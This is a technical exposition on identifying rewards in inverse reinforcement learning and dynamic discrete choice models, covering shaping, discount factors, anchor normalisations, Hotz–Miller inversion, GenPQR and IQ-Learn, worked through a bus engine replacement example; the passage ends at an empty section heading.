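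Another common restriction in machine learning is that the reward depends only on the state. Shaping preserves this restriction only if, in each state, all actions lead to the same expected Φ. When transitions are deterministic, Φ must be equal at any two states that the agent can reach in one step from the same state. Cao and colleagues call two such states linked, and prove that the analyst can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if chains of links connect all the states. This condition fails for a driver who alternates between a depot and various customers, because the customers are linked to one another but not to the depot. Adding c to the depot's reward and subtracting c/β from every customer's therefore leaves the driver's choices unchanged.

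The restriction to state-only rewards can also be tested. The engine's two states are linked, but each action leads to the same next state from either, so a state-only reward would make the owner replace good and worn engines equally often. Replacement frequencies of 20 and 41 per cent are inconsistent with such a reward.

A known end date also helps, because the same reward then produces different behaviour as the end approaches. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analysed deterministic problems with a known end date, and Cao and colleagues extended the analysis to random transitions and any known final payoff. In the engine example, two months of choices are enough. Suppose that owners will scrap their buses after next month and receive nothing for them. In the final month they replace 12 per cent of good engines and 27 per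 cent of worn ones, so the reward for keeping exceeds the reward for replacing by 2 in the good state and by 1 in the worn state. A month earlier, they replace 22 per cent of good engines. The analyst can use the increase from 12 per cent to work out how much owners value entering the last month with a good engine, and can then compare rewards across the two states, which leaves only the constant unknown.

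### The discount factor

The reward log π also gives a short proof that choices do not identify the discount factor β. Every state has a value of zero under this reward, so discounting has no effect and log π reproduces the same behaviour for any β.

Economists look for variation that affects future payoffs but not current ones. Suppose an engine moves one step each month, from new to aged to worn, unless the owner replaces it. New and aged engines cost nothing to run, a worn one costs 1 a month, and a replacement always costs 2. An owner who cared only about the current month would replace new and aged engines equally often. An owner with β = 0.9 replaces 16.8 per cent of new engines, 26.2 per cent of aged ones and 49.1 per cent of worn ones.

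Replacing always leads to a new engine at the same cost, so the difference in value between an aged and a worn engine is log(0.491/0.262) ≈ 0.628. The log odds of keeping are 0.565 higher for a new engine than for an aged one. Both have the same running costs, so this difference must equal β times 0.628, which gives β = 0.565/0.628 ≈ 0.90.

Abbring and Daljord call the assumption that two rewards are equal in this way an exclusion restriction. They prove that one such restriction in general only narrows the discount factor to a set of isolated values, which is finite if values very close to 1 are excluded. Applied researchers had often assumed that one restriction was enough to determine the discount factor. In one of the paper's examples, with three states and two actions, the same choices fit discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95. This can happen because an impatient agent facing large differences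 in future value can respond in the same way as a patient agent facing small ones. The problem does not arise in the engine example because a replacement erases the effect of earlier choices.

Their method also requires the reference action's reward to be known up to a constant, as it is here if replacement costs the same in every state. The restriction makes the model testable, because some patterns of choice are inconsistent with every discount factor.

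Two recent papers extend this approach. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) considers people who give extra weight to the present. Their behavior is modeled with a second discount parameter, so at least two exclusion restrictions are needed. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) replaces equalities between rewards with restrictions on the shape of the payoff function. For an engine, one might assume that running costs never fall as mileage rises.

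### What the agent believes

As Rawat and Rust note, people choose based on what they believe their actions will lead to. The analyst rarely observes those beliefs, so all the calculations above that recover rewards rely on rational expectations, the assumption that beliefs match the transition law.

Choices alone cannot test the assumption, for the same reason that they cannot identify β. If the reward is log π, every state has value zero, so the observed behaviour is optimal whatever the agent believes about the next state.

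Suppose that half of the good engines an owner keeps stay good for another month, but the owner believes that all of them wear out. If replacement truly costs 2 and running a worn engine costs 1, the owner behaves as in the original example. An analyst who takes the true wear rate from the log, and correctly assumes that a good engine costs nothing to run and that replacement costs the same in both states, will estimate these costs at 1.68 and 0.68. The model fits the choices perfectly, but the estimates are wrong because the analyst has mistaken the effect of the owner's pessimism for a difference in preferences. If the owner then learns the true wear rate, the share of worn engines replaced rises from 41 to 47 per cent, because a new engine is now worth more to the owner. The analyst's model predicts no change, because the analyst assumed that the owner already knew the true rate.

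Wrong beliefs can also make data from a second environment misleading. Suppose the better oil arrives and the owner does not notice. The owner's behaviour stays the same although the transition law has changed. Under rational expectations, the only rewards consistent with both sets of data are then log π plus a constant. The analyst would conclude that the future does not affect the owner's choices, when in fact the owner was planning as if the oil had not changed. Asking owners how long they expect an engine to last would help to tell these cases apart.

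## What does fixing one action's reward achieve, and at what cost?

If an analyst knows the reward of one action, called the anchor action, in every state, they can work out the reward of every other action from the choice probabilities. The choices leave one number per state undetermined, and the anchor's reward supplies it. But that reward has to come from outside the choice data, and a wrong value fits the observed choices as well as the right one. A wrong value affects some predictions about changed conditions but not others.

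### Working out the other rewards

Write a* for the anchor action, which may differ between states, and g(s) for its known reward. The softmax rule gives Q(s,a) = V(s) + σ log π(a|s) for every action. For the anchor, Q also equals g(s) plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Equating the two expressions gives

V(s) = g(s) − σ log π(a*|s) + β Σ p(s′|s,a*) V(s′)

Only V is unknown, and it enters linearly, so the analyst has one linear equation per state. As with the soft Bellman equation, discounting ensures that there is only one solution. The softmax rule then gives Q for every action, and the last step is

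r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − β Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

Kang proves Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 result this way. For the engine with σ = 1, suppose the analyst knows that a replacement costs 2 in both states. Replacing always leads to a good engine, so V(good) = −2 + 1.596 + 0.9 V(good), which gives V(good) = −4.04. Then V(worn) = −2 + 0.895 + 0.9 V(good) ≈ −4.74. Keeping a good engine has Q = V(good) − 0.227 ≈ −4.27, and subtracting 0.9 V(worn) leaves a reward of 0. The same steps give a reward of −1 for keeping a worn engine.

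The anchor should be an action that people take fairly often, because the equation uses the logarithm of its probability. If the true probability is 1 per cent and the sample estimate is 0.5 per cent, the logarithm is off by 0.69. If the true probability is 50 per cent, the same half-point error changes the logarithm by only 0.01.

### Anchors with neural networks

Geng, Nassif and colleagues (2020), in *Deep PQR*, adapted this calculation to problems with too many states to list. The initials stand for policy, Q-function and reward, which the method estimates in that order. Any imitation-learning method can supply the policy. To find the anchor's Q-values, the method takes only the records in which the agent chose the anchor and trains a neural network on them in rounds. In each round, the target for state s is

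g(s) + β [ Q(s′,a*) − σ log π(a*|s′) ]

where s′ is the recorded next state and Q(s′,a*) comes from the previous round's network. The bracket is the value of the next state, written in terms of the anchor. Log ratios of choice probabilities then give Q for the other actions. Finally, another network learns to predict the bracket from the current state and action, and subtracting its discounted prediction from Q leaves the reward.

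Geng and colleagues prove that the method recovers the true reward when the policy and the transition law are known, and they bound the error when the transition law is unknown. They demonstrate it on simulated data and on airlines' decisions to enter markets. They usually fix the reward for inaction, since a firm that stays out of a market earns nothing there. But an airline that stays out can fly the aircraft elsewhere. If the profit from doing so varies with the season, the reward for staying out does too, unless the analyst counts the lost profit as a cost of entering.

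Using only the anchor records also wastes data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) estimates the Q-function with methods that can share information across actions. In its experiments, this approach was more stable than Deep PQR when the anchor was rare or there were many actions. The estimator in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* also relies on an anchor.

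### Fixing an average instead

Van der Laan and colleagues show that when no single action's reward is known, knowing the average reward of some reference policy in every state is enough to identify the reward function. Rawat and Rust mention the special case in which that average is zero. Using an anchor is the case in which the reference policy always takes the one action whose reward is known.

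Let ν(a|s) be the reference policy and g(s) its known average reward, with σ = 1. The analyst takes log π(a|s) − g(s) as a temporary reward and computes W(s,a), the ordinary value of taking action a and following ν afterwards, with no entropy bonus. Writing w(s) for the average of W(s,a) under ν, the reward is

r(s,a) = g(s) + W(s,a) − w(s)

This reward's average under ν is g(s), as required. It also reproduces the behaviour, because substituting the definition of W turns the formula into log π(a|s) − w(s) + β Σ p(s′|s,a) w(s′), which differs from log π only by reward shaping, and shaping leaves choices unchanged.

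Suppose the workshop's accounts show average monthly spending of 0.41 on buses with good engines and 1.41 on buses with worn ones, but do not separate repairs from replacements. The analyst can still recover all four rewards by taking the owner's policy as ν. This requires the accounts to leave out costs that belong to the shocks, such as overtime when the service bays are full. Owners tend to replace engines when those costs are low, so including them would bias the averages.

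Setting the average to zero merely for convenience can mislead. If the analyst assumed that choosing between keeping and replacing by coin toss had zero expected reward in each state, the estimated cost of a replacement would be 0.78 for a good engine and 0.28 for a worn one, so the same installation would seem to cost nearly three times as much when the old engine was good.

### Adversarial IRL's alternative

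Fu, Luo and Levine's adversarial IRL, published in 2018, tries to find the reward without knowing any part of it beforehand. It trains a policy and a classifier against each other. The classifier receives a transition, consisting of a state, an action and the next state, and estimates the probability that it came from the expert and not from the policy. The policy learns to produce transitions that the classifier attributes to the expert. The classifier's estimate has the form

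D = exp(f) / [ exp(f) + π(a|s) ], with f = g(s) + βh(s′) − h(s)

Here π is the policy being trained, and g and h are neural networks. Ideally, g will learn the reward and h will capture the shaping term.

If training succeeds completely, the policy behaves like the expert and the classifier can do no better than output D = ½. Then exp(f) = π(a|s), so f is the logarithm of the expert's choice probability. Kang points out that economists already get this information from choice frequencies. Anything the method adds must come from how it splits f into g and h.

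The split is unique under four conditions. Suppose the true reward r(s) depends only on the state, and each action leads to a known next state. The expert's log-probability is then r(s) + βV(s′) − V(s), which has the same form as f. Let δ = g − r and Δ = h − V be the errors in the two networks. An exact optimum requires

δ(s) − Δ(s) + βΔ(s′) = 0

for every possible transition. For a given s, the first two terms are fixed, so Δ must be the same at every state that the agent can reach from s in one step. If chains of such links connect all the states, Δ equals some constant c everywhere, and δ equals (1 − β)c. The network g has then learned the true reward up to a constant.

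This argument fails if g may depend on the action, because the analyst can then choose any h and set g(s,a) = log π(a|s) − βh(s′) + h(s), so the data cannot separate g from h. Keeping g state-only does not help when the true reward depends on the action, because no state-only reward can reproduce choices like the engine owner's.

Random transitions cause a different problem, because f depends on the next state but the expert's choice probability does not. Suppose a good engine, if kept, wears out with probability one half. For f to equal log π(keep|good) whether or not the engine wears out, h(worn) must equal h(good). The shaping term is then constant, and an action-dependent g would return log π plus a constant, which still includes each action's effects on the future. Some later versions replace h(s′) with its estimated average. Kang says this makes an exact fit possible but does not by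 itself make the split unique.

The method requires the same links between states that Cao and colleagues require for recovering a state-only reward, so it cannot identify the rewards of the driver who alternates between a depot and customers. The last condition, an exact optimum, is hard to guarantee in practice because the policy must fully match the expert and the networks must be able to represent the solution.

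The method can still be useful for robots. Rawat and Rust describe a test by Fu and colleagues in which a simulated four-legged ant lost the use of two legs after training. A policy learned by adversarial imitation failed completely, but the reward learned by adversarial IRL let the ant develop a new crawling gait. Rawat and Rust add that the conditions rarely hold in economics, where payoffs usually depend on the action.

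### A reader's option to quit

An anchor can replace the requirement that rewards depend only on the state. Rawat and Rust report that Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) combined adversarial IRL with an anchor to study people who read fiction in paid instalments. At each instalment, a reader can continue or quit. Quitting has a reward of zero and ends the decision problem, so h is zero afterwards.

For quitting, f is therefore −h(s), and setting it equal to the log-probability gives h(s) = −log π(quit|s) at each state, without solving an equation that links the states. The reward for reading is log π(read|s) + h(s) minus the discounted expected h at the next episode. Suppose 10 per cent of readers quit at one episode and 5 per cent at the next, so h is about 2.30 at the first and 3.00 at the second. With β = 0.9, the reward for reading the first episode is −0.105 + 2.30 − 0.9 × 3.00, or about −0.50.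 The reward is negative, and readers read that episode because they want to reach the next one.

Lee, Sudhir and Wang used neural networks to represent the chapters' text and then predicted the effects of different pricing schemes. Among other things, they predicted that charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving weaker ones free would raise revenue.

The true value of quitting can differ from zero, provided it is constant. If quitting is always worth 1, the true reward for reading is 0.1 higher than the estimate in every state, but predicted choices stay correct as long as the discount factor does not change. The assumption becomes harmful when the value of quitting varies. If rival serials publish on Fridays and more readers quit then, the model will underestimate the reward for reading Friday episodes. The model also misdescribes readers who stop for a month and come back.

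### Normalisation or assumption?

Kang calls fixing one action's reward "a normalization, not a restriction", because it does not limit the preferences that the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because fixing that reward at the wrong value gives wrong rewards, and possibly wrong counterfactuals, even though the model fits the observed choices perfectly.

Suppose an analyst wrongly believes worn engines are hard to remove and fixes the reward for replacing one at −3, but correctly uses −2 for a good engine. The linear equation then gives V(worn) = −5.74 instead of −4.74, and the estimated rewards for keeping are 0.9 for a good engine and −1.1 for a worn one. Another analyst treats keeping as the "do nothing" action and sets its reward to zero in both states. The estimated rewards for replacement are then −1.1 for a good engine and −0.1 for a worn one.

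The table compares the true share of engines replaced each month with what each analyst would predict.

| Conditions | Engine | True share | Replacing a worn engine assumed to cost 3 | Keeping assumed free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | Good | 20.3% | 20.3% | 20.3% |
| | Worn | 40.9% | 40.9% | 40.9% |
| Subsidy of 1 per replacement | Good | 36.8% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| | Worn | 61.3% | 61.3% | 61.3% |
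| Replacement price halved | Good | 36.8% | 31.7% | 32.7% |
| | Worn | 61.3% | 67.5% | 44.4% |
| Good engines stop wearing out | Good | 11.9% | 5.2% | 25.0% |
| | Worn | 61.8% | 81.3% | 30.7% |

Both analysts predict the effect of the subsidy correctly. Adding a known amount to a reward doesn't change the estimation error, and that error is still a shaping term because the transition law is unchanged. Halving the price affects the owner in the same way as the subsidy, since the true price is 2. But each analyst halves a wrong estimate of the price, and so changes the reward by the wrong amount.

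The largest errors come from the change in wear. The analyst who overstated the cost of replacing a worn engine undervalues a worn engine by 1, and the estimated reward of 0.9 for keeping a good engine offsets the discounted loss when it wears out. Once good engines stop wearing out, there is no loss to offset, but the 0.9 remains in the reward every month, so the model values good engines far too highly.

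Welfare estimates can be even further off. An owner who starts with a good engine would actually gain 5.3 if wear ended. The analyst with the overstated cost would put the gain at 13.6. The analyst who assumed that keeping is free would report a loss of 2.1, because in that model wear has no cost and makes the next replacement cheaper.

Kang's description is therefore correct for behaviour in the observed environment, because some set of rewards reproduces the data whatever value the analyst gives the anchor. But the anchor restricts preferences, since fixing a reward at −3 rules out its true value of −2. Rawat and Rust's warning applies to predictions in a new environment.

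### Which predictions survive a wrong anchor

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), quoted by Rawat and Rust, urge caution about counterfactuals but find that important classes of them do not depend on the identifying assumption. For the logit model, the shaping theorem gives an exact test of whether a counterfactual prediction is correct despite a wrong anchor. A wrong anchor changes the estimated reward by a shaping term based on some function Φ. Predicted behaviour is correct if and only if that error is also a shaping term under the new transition law and discount factor, for every state and every action still available. Under the same condition, data from the new environment would not reveal that the reward is wrong.

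If transitions and discounting stay the same, the condition always holds. This covers known subsidies and charges, as well as the removal of an option. Van der Laan and colleagues show that the analyst can then identify the new behaviour and its value relative to the old. A new option that duplicates an existing one is safe too, because it has the same reward and consequences. The reward for an option that differs from all the existing ones must come from another source and be consistent with the anchor.

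If transitions change, the condition usually fails unless Φ is constant. Φ is constant whenever the analyst misjudges the anchor's reward by the same amount e in every state. Every estimated reward is then off by e. This does not affect choices in an infinite-horizon problem that the agent cannot leave, even if engines wear differently or the owner becomes more patient. For example, setting the replacement reward to zero in both states gives a reward of 2 for keeping a good engine and 1 for keeping a worn one, and the model correctly predicts the effect of eliminating wear. It could not predict the effect of halving the replacement price without outside information about that price.

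The variation in the anchor's reward between states therefore matters most. A good anchor is an action whose reward is likely to be the same in every state, or whose variation is on record. Doing nothing to an engine is a poor anchor because its cost rises with wear.

### How Rust handled the replacement cost

In his bus study, Rust estimated the replacement cost together with the running costs, then used the bus company's cost figures to convert the estimates into dollars. Van der Laan and colleagues also list the replacement cost among the parameters that classical methods aim to estimate. Kang gives the study as an example of an anchor and mistakenly says that the payoff from replacement was part of the model's specification and not something to estimate.

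Rust could estimate the replacement cost because he assumed it was the same at every mileage and set the running cost of a bus with a fresh engine to zero. With 90 mileage bands, a constant replacement cost imposes 89 equalities, and the zero adds one more restriction, which makes one for each state, as with an anchor. Treating replacement as an anchor with zero reward would have produced the same model with a constant added to every reward. The two descriptions differ on whether Rust estimated the replacement cost, but in both of them 89 of the 90 restrictions come from holding it constant across mileage.

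That assumption would be wrong if a dealer paid less for an old engine with high mileage. Replacement would then cost more at high mileage, and a model with a constant replacement cost would count part of the difference as running costs. Rust also restricts running costs to be linear in mileage, so the data could show that his model fits badly. Without a restriction of that kind, models with and without the trade-in effect would fit the choice records equally well, and only the dealer's price list could show which is correct.

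## Can rewards be estimated without solving the decision problem?

Rewards can be estimated without solving the decision problem if we can reliably estimate from the log how often people take each action in each state. Rust's estimator and maximum causal entropy IRL both solve the soft Bellman equation again for every guess at the reward weights. But the observed choice frequencies already reflect the solution under the true rewards. In 1993 Hotz and Miller showed economists how to estimate rewards from those frequencies, and IRL researchers later adopted the idea.

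### From frequencies to a linear system

Owners in the engine example replace 20.3 per cent of good engines and 40.9 per cent of worn ones. With σ = 1, keeping a worn engine is worth 0.37 more than replacing it, as in the earlier inversion example, and keeping a good engine is worth log(0.797/0.203) ≈ 1.37 more. These differences include the effects of each action on later months, so the analyst also needs the values of the two states to recover the rewards.

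The shock to a chosen action averages −log π(a|s), so the value of a state is

V(s) = Σ π(a|s) [ r(s,a) − log π(a|s) + β Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

The analyst takes π from the log, which leaves V as the only unknown for any given reward. V enters linearly, so there is one linear equation per state. Write θ₁ for the weight on keeping a worn engine and θ₂ for the weight on replacing an engine. Solving the two equations gives

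V(good) = 3.58 θ₁ + 3.27 θ₂ + 6.08

V(worn) = 4.08 θ₁ + 3.45 θ₂ + 6.23

The coefficients are the discounted feature counts from each starting state, and the constants are discounted entropy. The analyst calculates them once, because they don't depend on the weights. The two gaps in value then give

−θ₂ − 0.9 [ V(good) − V(worn) ] = 1.37

θ₁ − θ₂ − 0.9 [ V(good) − V(worn) ] = 0.37

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives θ₁ = −1, and substituting that back gives θ₂ ≈ −2. These are the true weights.

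This method still needs the transition law. Kang argues that Hotz and Miller's approach replaces a computational burden with a statistical one. The data needed to estimate the transition law grows very quickly with the number of continuous state variables, and errors in that estimate carry through to the estimated values.

### Choice probabilities in IRL

Sharma, Kitani and Groeger brought the method into IRL in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities*. Their algorithm counts choices in the demonstrations and inverts the matrix of the linear system once. For each guess at the weights, it multiplies the inverse by the current rewards and shock averages to get the state values, then computes a softmax policy from them. Like maximum entropy IRL, it uses a forward pass to predict the feature counts and then adjusts the weights, but the matrix multiplication replaces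 the backward pass.

They tested it on two kinds of grid, Gridworld and Objectworld. In Gridworld, an agent heads for a target among obstacles while wind pushes it to a random neighbouring cell 30 per cent of the time. Objectworld is the grid of coloured objects that Sanghvi and colleagues later used. The table gives training times in seconds.

| Task | Maximum entropy | Choice probabilities | Speed-up |
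|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld, 32 × 32 | 584 | 271 | 2.2 |
| Gridworld, 64 × 64 | 1,813 | 552 | 3.3 |
| Gridworld, 128 × 128 | 15,062 | 3,119 | 4.8 |
| Objectworld, 16 × 16, 2 colours | 1,623 | 296 | 5.5 |
| Objectworld, 32 × 32, 2 colours | 9,116 | 1,580 | 5.8 |
| Objectworld, 32 × 32, 8 colours | 19,446 | 4,799 | 4.1 |

Each Gridworld run used 50 gradient steps. The new method was only two to five times faster than maximum entropy IRL, even though it avoids solving the decision problem 50 times. The speed-up is probably this small because both algorithms repeat the forward pass. As the discount factor β rose, the training time of maximum entropy IRL increased almost exponentially, while that of the new method barely changed.

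Sharma, Kitani and Groeger state in their abstract that the speed did not reduce the quality of the recovered rewards. Their results support this only when demonstrations are plentiful. With the single target, the two methods needed similar amounts of data. A harder version of Gridworld used a 16 × 16 grid divided into blocks of four cells, each with its own reward, which was usually zero. Both methods did poorly there with fewer than 20 demonstrations. With more, maximum entropy IRL approached the expert's performance first, and the choice-probability method caught up after about 60. In Objectworld, maximum entropy IRL needed about 20 demonstrations and the choice-probability method about 40. Sanghvi and colleagues later found the same weakness in their tests.

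### How noisy frequencies affect the weights

An error in the choice frequency for one state may have little effect on the estimated rewards. Suppose an analyst knows that running a worn engine costs 1 and has many records of worn engines but few of good ones. The analyst estimates the replacement cost from decisions about worn engines, so the frequency for good engines affects the estimate only through the state values.

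| Recorded share of good engines replaced | Estimated replacement cost |
|---|---|
| 20.3% (true share) | 2.00 |
| 10% | 1.97 |
| 0% | 1.80 |

Halving the share barely changes the estimate. The owner's policy maximises expected reward plus entropy, so a small error in the policy has almost no effect on the values at the true weights. A large error does change them, but a second round can reduce it. At the fitted cost of 1.80, the model implies that owners replace 20.3 per cent of good engines, and using that share in the linear system gives a cost of exactly 2. The nested pseudo-likelihood method repeats the calculation in this way.

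Action frequencies are harder to estimate in the 16 × 16 grid, which has 256 cells with four actions each. A few demonstrations leave many cells with one visit or none, so most of the estimated frequencies are badly wrong. Maximum entropy IRL avoids this problem by deriving the behaviour in unvisited cells from the reward.

### Classification and a few regressions

A table of frequencies is useless when hardly any state occurs twice. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025) replaced the table with a classifier that predicts the action from the state, and replaced the linear system with a series of regressions. In a revision titled *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, they named the method GenPQR because it generalises Deep PQR.

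GenPQR uses the normalisation from the last section, in which a reference policy ν has a known average reward g(s) in every state. The temporary values W introduced there solve the linear equation

W(s,a) = log π(a|s) − g(s) + β Σ p(s′|s,a) Σ ν(a′|s′) W(s′,a′)

The method has three steps:

1. Train a classifier on the log to estimate log π(a|s).
2. Start with W = 0. For each entry (s, a, s′), calculate log π(a|s) − g(s) + β Σ ν(a′|s′) W(s′,a′) using the current W, and train a regression to predict this number from s and a. The regression becomes the new W, and the step repeats.
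3. Subtract the average of W under ν in each state and add g(s), which gives the reward.

Each regression target uses the next state recorded in the data, and the regression averages over the next states that follow similar states and actions, so the method does not require an estimate of the transition law.

Each round of regression extends W by one month. The paper's neural-network experiments use eight rounds with β = 0.9, which leaves out the 43 per cent (0.9⁸) of the total discounted weight that lies beyond eight months. The reward depends only on how W differs between actions. If today's action has little influence on the state eight months later, the missing part is nearly the same for every action and cancels.

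Much of this is Hotz and Miller's method in different terms. The choice frequencies they use are a simple classifier. The abstract's main result is that a linear equation involving the observed policy characterises the best-fitting solution, which follows from Hotz and Miller's inversion and Magnac and Thesmar's normalisation. Economists' temporal-difference estimators had also used recorded next states in place of a transition law. The revised paper draws only one explicit parallel with Hotz and Miller's result, concerning differences in value. Its own contributions are a wider choice of normalisations, an extension to continuous actions, and error bounds that apply to any classifier and regression method.

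### What the error bounds require

The main bound says that the typical error in the reward is at most

√C × [ error in W + (1 + β√D/(1 − β)) × error in log π ]

Here "error in W" means the error that the regressions add. C is the largest ratio of ν(a|s) to π(a|s), and D measures how well the data log covers the states that matter under ν. If ν is the observed policy and the data log is long, C and D are both 1. With β = 0.9, the reward error can then be as large as the regression error plus ten times the error in log π.

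With an anchor action, ν(a|s) is 1 for the anchor, so C is one over the anchor's lowest choice probability in any state. If people choose the anchor 1 per cent of the time in some state, the bound is multiplied by at least ten. A second bound, for the regression procedure above, also grows as the least likely action becomes rarer, and it includes a term for functions the regression can't represent.

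D can be infinite even in simple problems. It is finite only if an agent who always followed ν would keep visiting every state that the logged choices lead to. In the engine example, an agent who always replaced the engine would never have a worn one, so D and the bound are infinite when replacement is the anchor. The linear equations still recovered the engine's rewards exactly from the true probabilities, so the method can work even when the theorem's conditions fail.

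### The experiments

The experiments use simulated agents that follow the softmax rule, with five continuous state variables and deterministic transitions. The first comparison has five actions, and Deep PQR and GenPQR start from the same estimated policy. The table gives the mean squared error of the recovered rewards over 100 runs.

| Demonstrations | Anchor's share of choices | Deep PQR | GenPQR |
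|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Deep PQR's reliance on the anchor records increased its error most when those records were scarce. With 2,500 demonstrations and 40 actions, its error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

Whether GenPQR is more accurate than Deep PQR also depends on which off-the-shelf learning methods it uses. With 1,000 demonstrations, Deep PQR's error was 0.79. GenPQR's was 0.37 with an ordinary classifier and neural-network regressions, but 1.07 when boosted decision trees replaced the neural networks.

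Maximum entropy IRL has an error of 1.17 on the same test, but the comparison is unfair because the experiment treats the learned Q-function as the method's reward estimate. Even a perfectly learned Q-function would differ from the reward.

In another experiment, similar to the example of the workshop's accounts, one data set records choices among 20 actions. A second records outcomes without the actions and is used to estimate the average reward in each state. With 5,000 sequences in the second set, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 when GenPQR used only an anchor. Replacing the estimated policy and averages with the true ones reduced the error to 0.10, so about half of the 0.21 came from errors in those estimates.

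### Reading the reward off Q

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, avoid repeated solution in another way. One of them, Stefano Ermon, had led the study of East African herders, but the paper cites no econometrics. It starts from the fact that every Q-function satisfies the soft Bellman equation for exactly one reward:

r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − β Σ p(s′|s,a) log Σ exp(Q(s′,a′))

The algorithm therefore searches over Q-functions and calculates the reward afterwards. For a fixed log, one version maximises

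average of log π_Q(a|s) − (1/4α) × average of r_Q(s,a)²

where π_Q is the softmax policy for Q, α is a constant, and both averages run over the expert's data. The first term is the ordinary log-likelihood of the choices. The second penalises large rewards.

The method imitates very well. With one demonstration of a simulated humanoid walking, and training in the simulator, it scored 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the expert and 645 for the best competing method. Garg and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between learned and true rewards for a simulated hopping robot.

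That correlation doesn't show that the method identifies rewards in general. Rewards related by shaping fit the choices equally well, so only the penalty chooses among them, as Kang points out. In the engine example, with unlimited data from owners who start with good engines and a very small penalty, it would choose these:

| State | Action | True reward | Reward with the smallest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
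| Good | Keep | 0 | 0.07 |
| Good | Replace | −2 | −0.99 |
| Worn | Keep | −1 | 0.12 |
| Worn | Replace | −2 | 0.06 |

The chosen rewards reproduce the owner's behaviour exactly, but they make running a worn engine slightly more rewarding than running a good one. If good engines stopped wearing out, a model with these rewards would predict that owners replace 26 per cent of them a month, instead of the true 12 per cent. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics and don't transfer easily.

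The demonstrations also don't determine Q-values in states that the expert never visits. Suppose engines can break down, but no engine in the log did. A broken engine then appears in neither average, so any Q-values for it fit equally well, and the network's extrapolation determines them. When the algorithm can act in the environment, it also learns from states that its own policy reaches. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes a related risk, that a soft-Q objective can give an undemonstrated action a higher Q-value than one the expert took. It proposes keeping Q-values lower outside the demonstrated states, because unfamiliar states may be unsafe.

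Zeng and colleagues (2023) also penalise values outside the data. Their method uses an estimated transition law and solves the decision problem again for each candidate reward. That makes it closer to Rust's method, although Kang calls it essentially a neural version of Hotz and Miller's.

### The price of rarely chosen actions

Methods that start from log π save computation, but log π is hard to estimate for rare actions. To estimate log π(a|s) with a standard error of 0.1, an analyst needs about 140 visits to the state if people choose the action 41 per cent of the time, 390 visits at 20 per cent and 9,900 at 1 per cent. After 100 visits, there is a 37 per cent chance that the 1 per cent action has never appeared, in which case the logarithm of its observed frequency is minus infinity. The GenPQR experiments avoid this by raising any estimated probability below 0.01 to about that level,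 but if the true probability is 0.001, the logarithm is then too high by about 2.3.

The normalisation determines how far such an error spreads. Suppose a small log shows owners replacing 10 per cent of good engines instead of 20.3 per cent, with every other input correct. One analyst uses replacement as the anchor, with its true cost of 2, and another uses the workshop's average spending in each state.

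| Reward | True | Replacement as anchor | Known average spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a good engine | 0 | 1.46 | −0.14 |
| Replace a good engine | −2 | −2 (assumed) | −2.80 |
| Keep a worn engine | −1 | −0.36 | −1.07 |
| Replace a worn engine | −2 | −2 (assumed) | −1.90 |

With the anchor, the error of 0.71 in log π recurs in every future month of the calculation, which raises V(good) from −4.04 to 3.03 and distorts both rewards for keeping. The average weights each action's log probability by how often owners choose it, so most of the error stays in the reward of the rare action.

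If a few features describe the reward well, an analyst with a small log can avoid much of this by solving the decision problem for each guess at the weights. Every choice in the log then helps to estimate the same few weights, and the fitted model gives the probabilities of rare actions.

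## What do temporal-difference and neural methods add to econometrics?

Temporal-difference methods use the next states recorded in the data, so economists can estimate preferences without modelling how states evolve. Neural networks can approximate values or rewards that depend on many variables at once. Both help most when the state has too many variables to list every possible state in a table, as the nested fixed point algorithm and Hotz and Miller's original method require.

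### How quickly the tables grow

Rust's bus model had 90 states, one for each mileage band. Adding four more variables with 90 levels each would give 90⁵, or about 5.9 billion states. Richard Bellman called this problem the curse of dimensionality. According to Rawat and Rust, the work in one pass of repeated substitution grows with the square of the number of states. Policy iteration needs far fewer passes, but the work in each pass grows with the cube.

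A coarser grid makes the decision problem easier to solve, but the transition law is still hard to estimate. Five variables with six levels each have 7,776 combinations, and a full table of the probabilities of moving between them has about 60 million entries. Economists usually assume a formula instead, for example that each variable depends on its previous value plus normally distributed noise. If the formula is wrong, the estimated rewards may be wrong too. Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025) warn in *Temporal-Difference Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that if the law is estimated without a formula and put into the usual likelihood, the estimated reward weights converge much more slowly as the sample grows.

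### Learning from recorded successors

Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton formulated in 1988, updates an estimated value after each step of experience. Let h(s,a) be the discounted total of some feature z, starting with action a in state s and continuing with the owners' usual behaviour. Each record supplies the next state s′ and the next action a′, and the update is

new h(s,a) = old h(s,a) + α [ z(s,a) + βh(s′,a′) − old h(s,a) ]

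The term in brackets is the temporal-difference error. A single successor state may be atypical, but successors have the right distribution on average, so the analyst never needs to write down p(s′|s,a).

Adusumilli and Eckardt estimate one such function h for each feature. They also estimate a function g(s,a), the discounted total of future shocks, using −log π(a′|s′) as the average shock to next month's action. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(Σ θ(k)h_k(s,a) + g(s,a)). Given h and g, the analyst can estimate the weights θ by an ordinary logit regression. For the engine, h and g contain the same discounted feature counts and entropy as Hotz and Miller's linear system.

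### Why squaring the error gives the wrong answer

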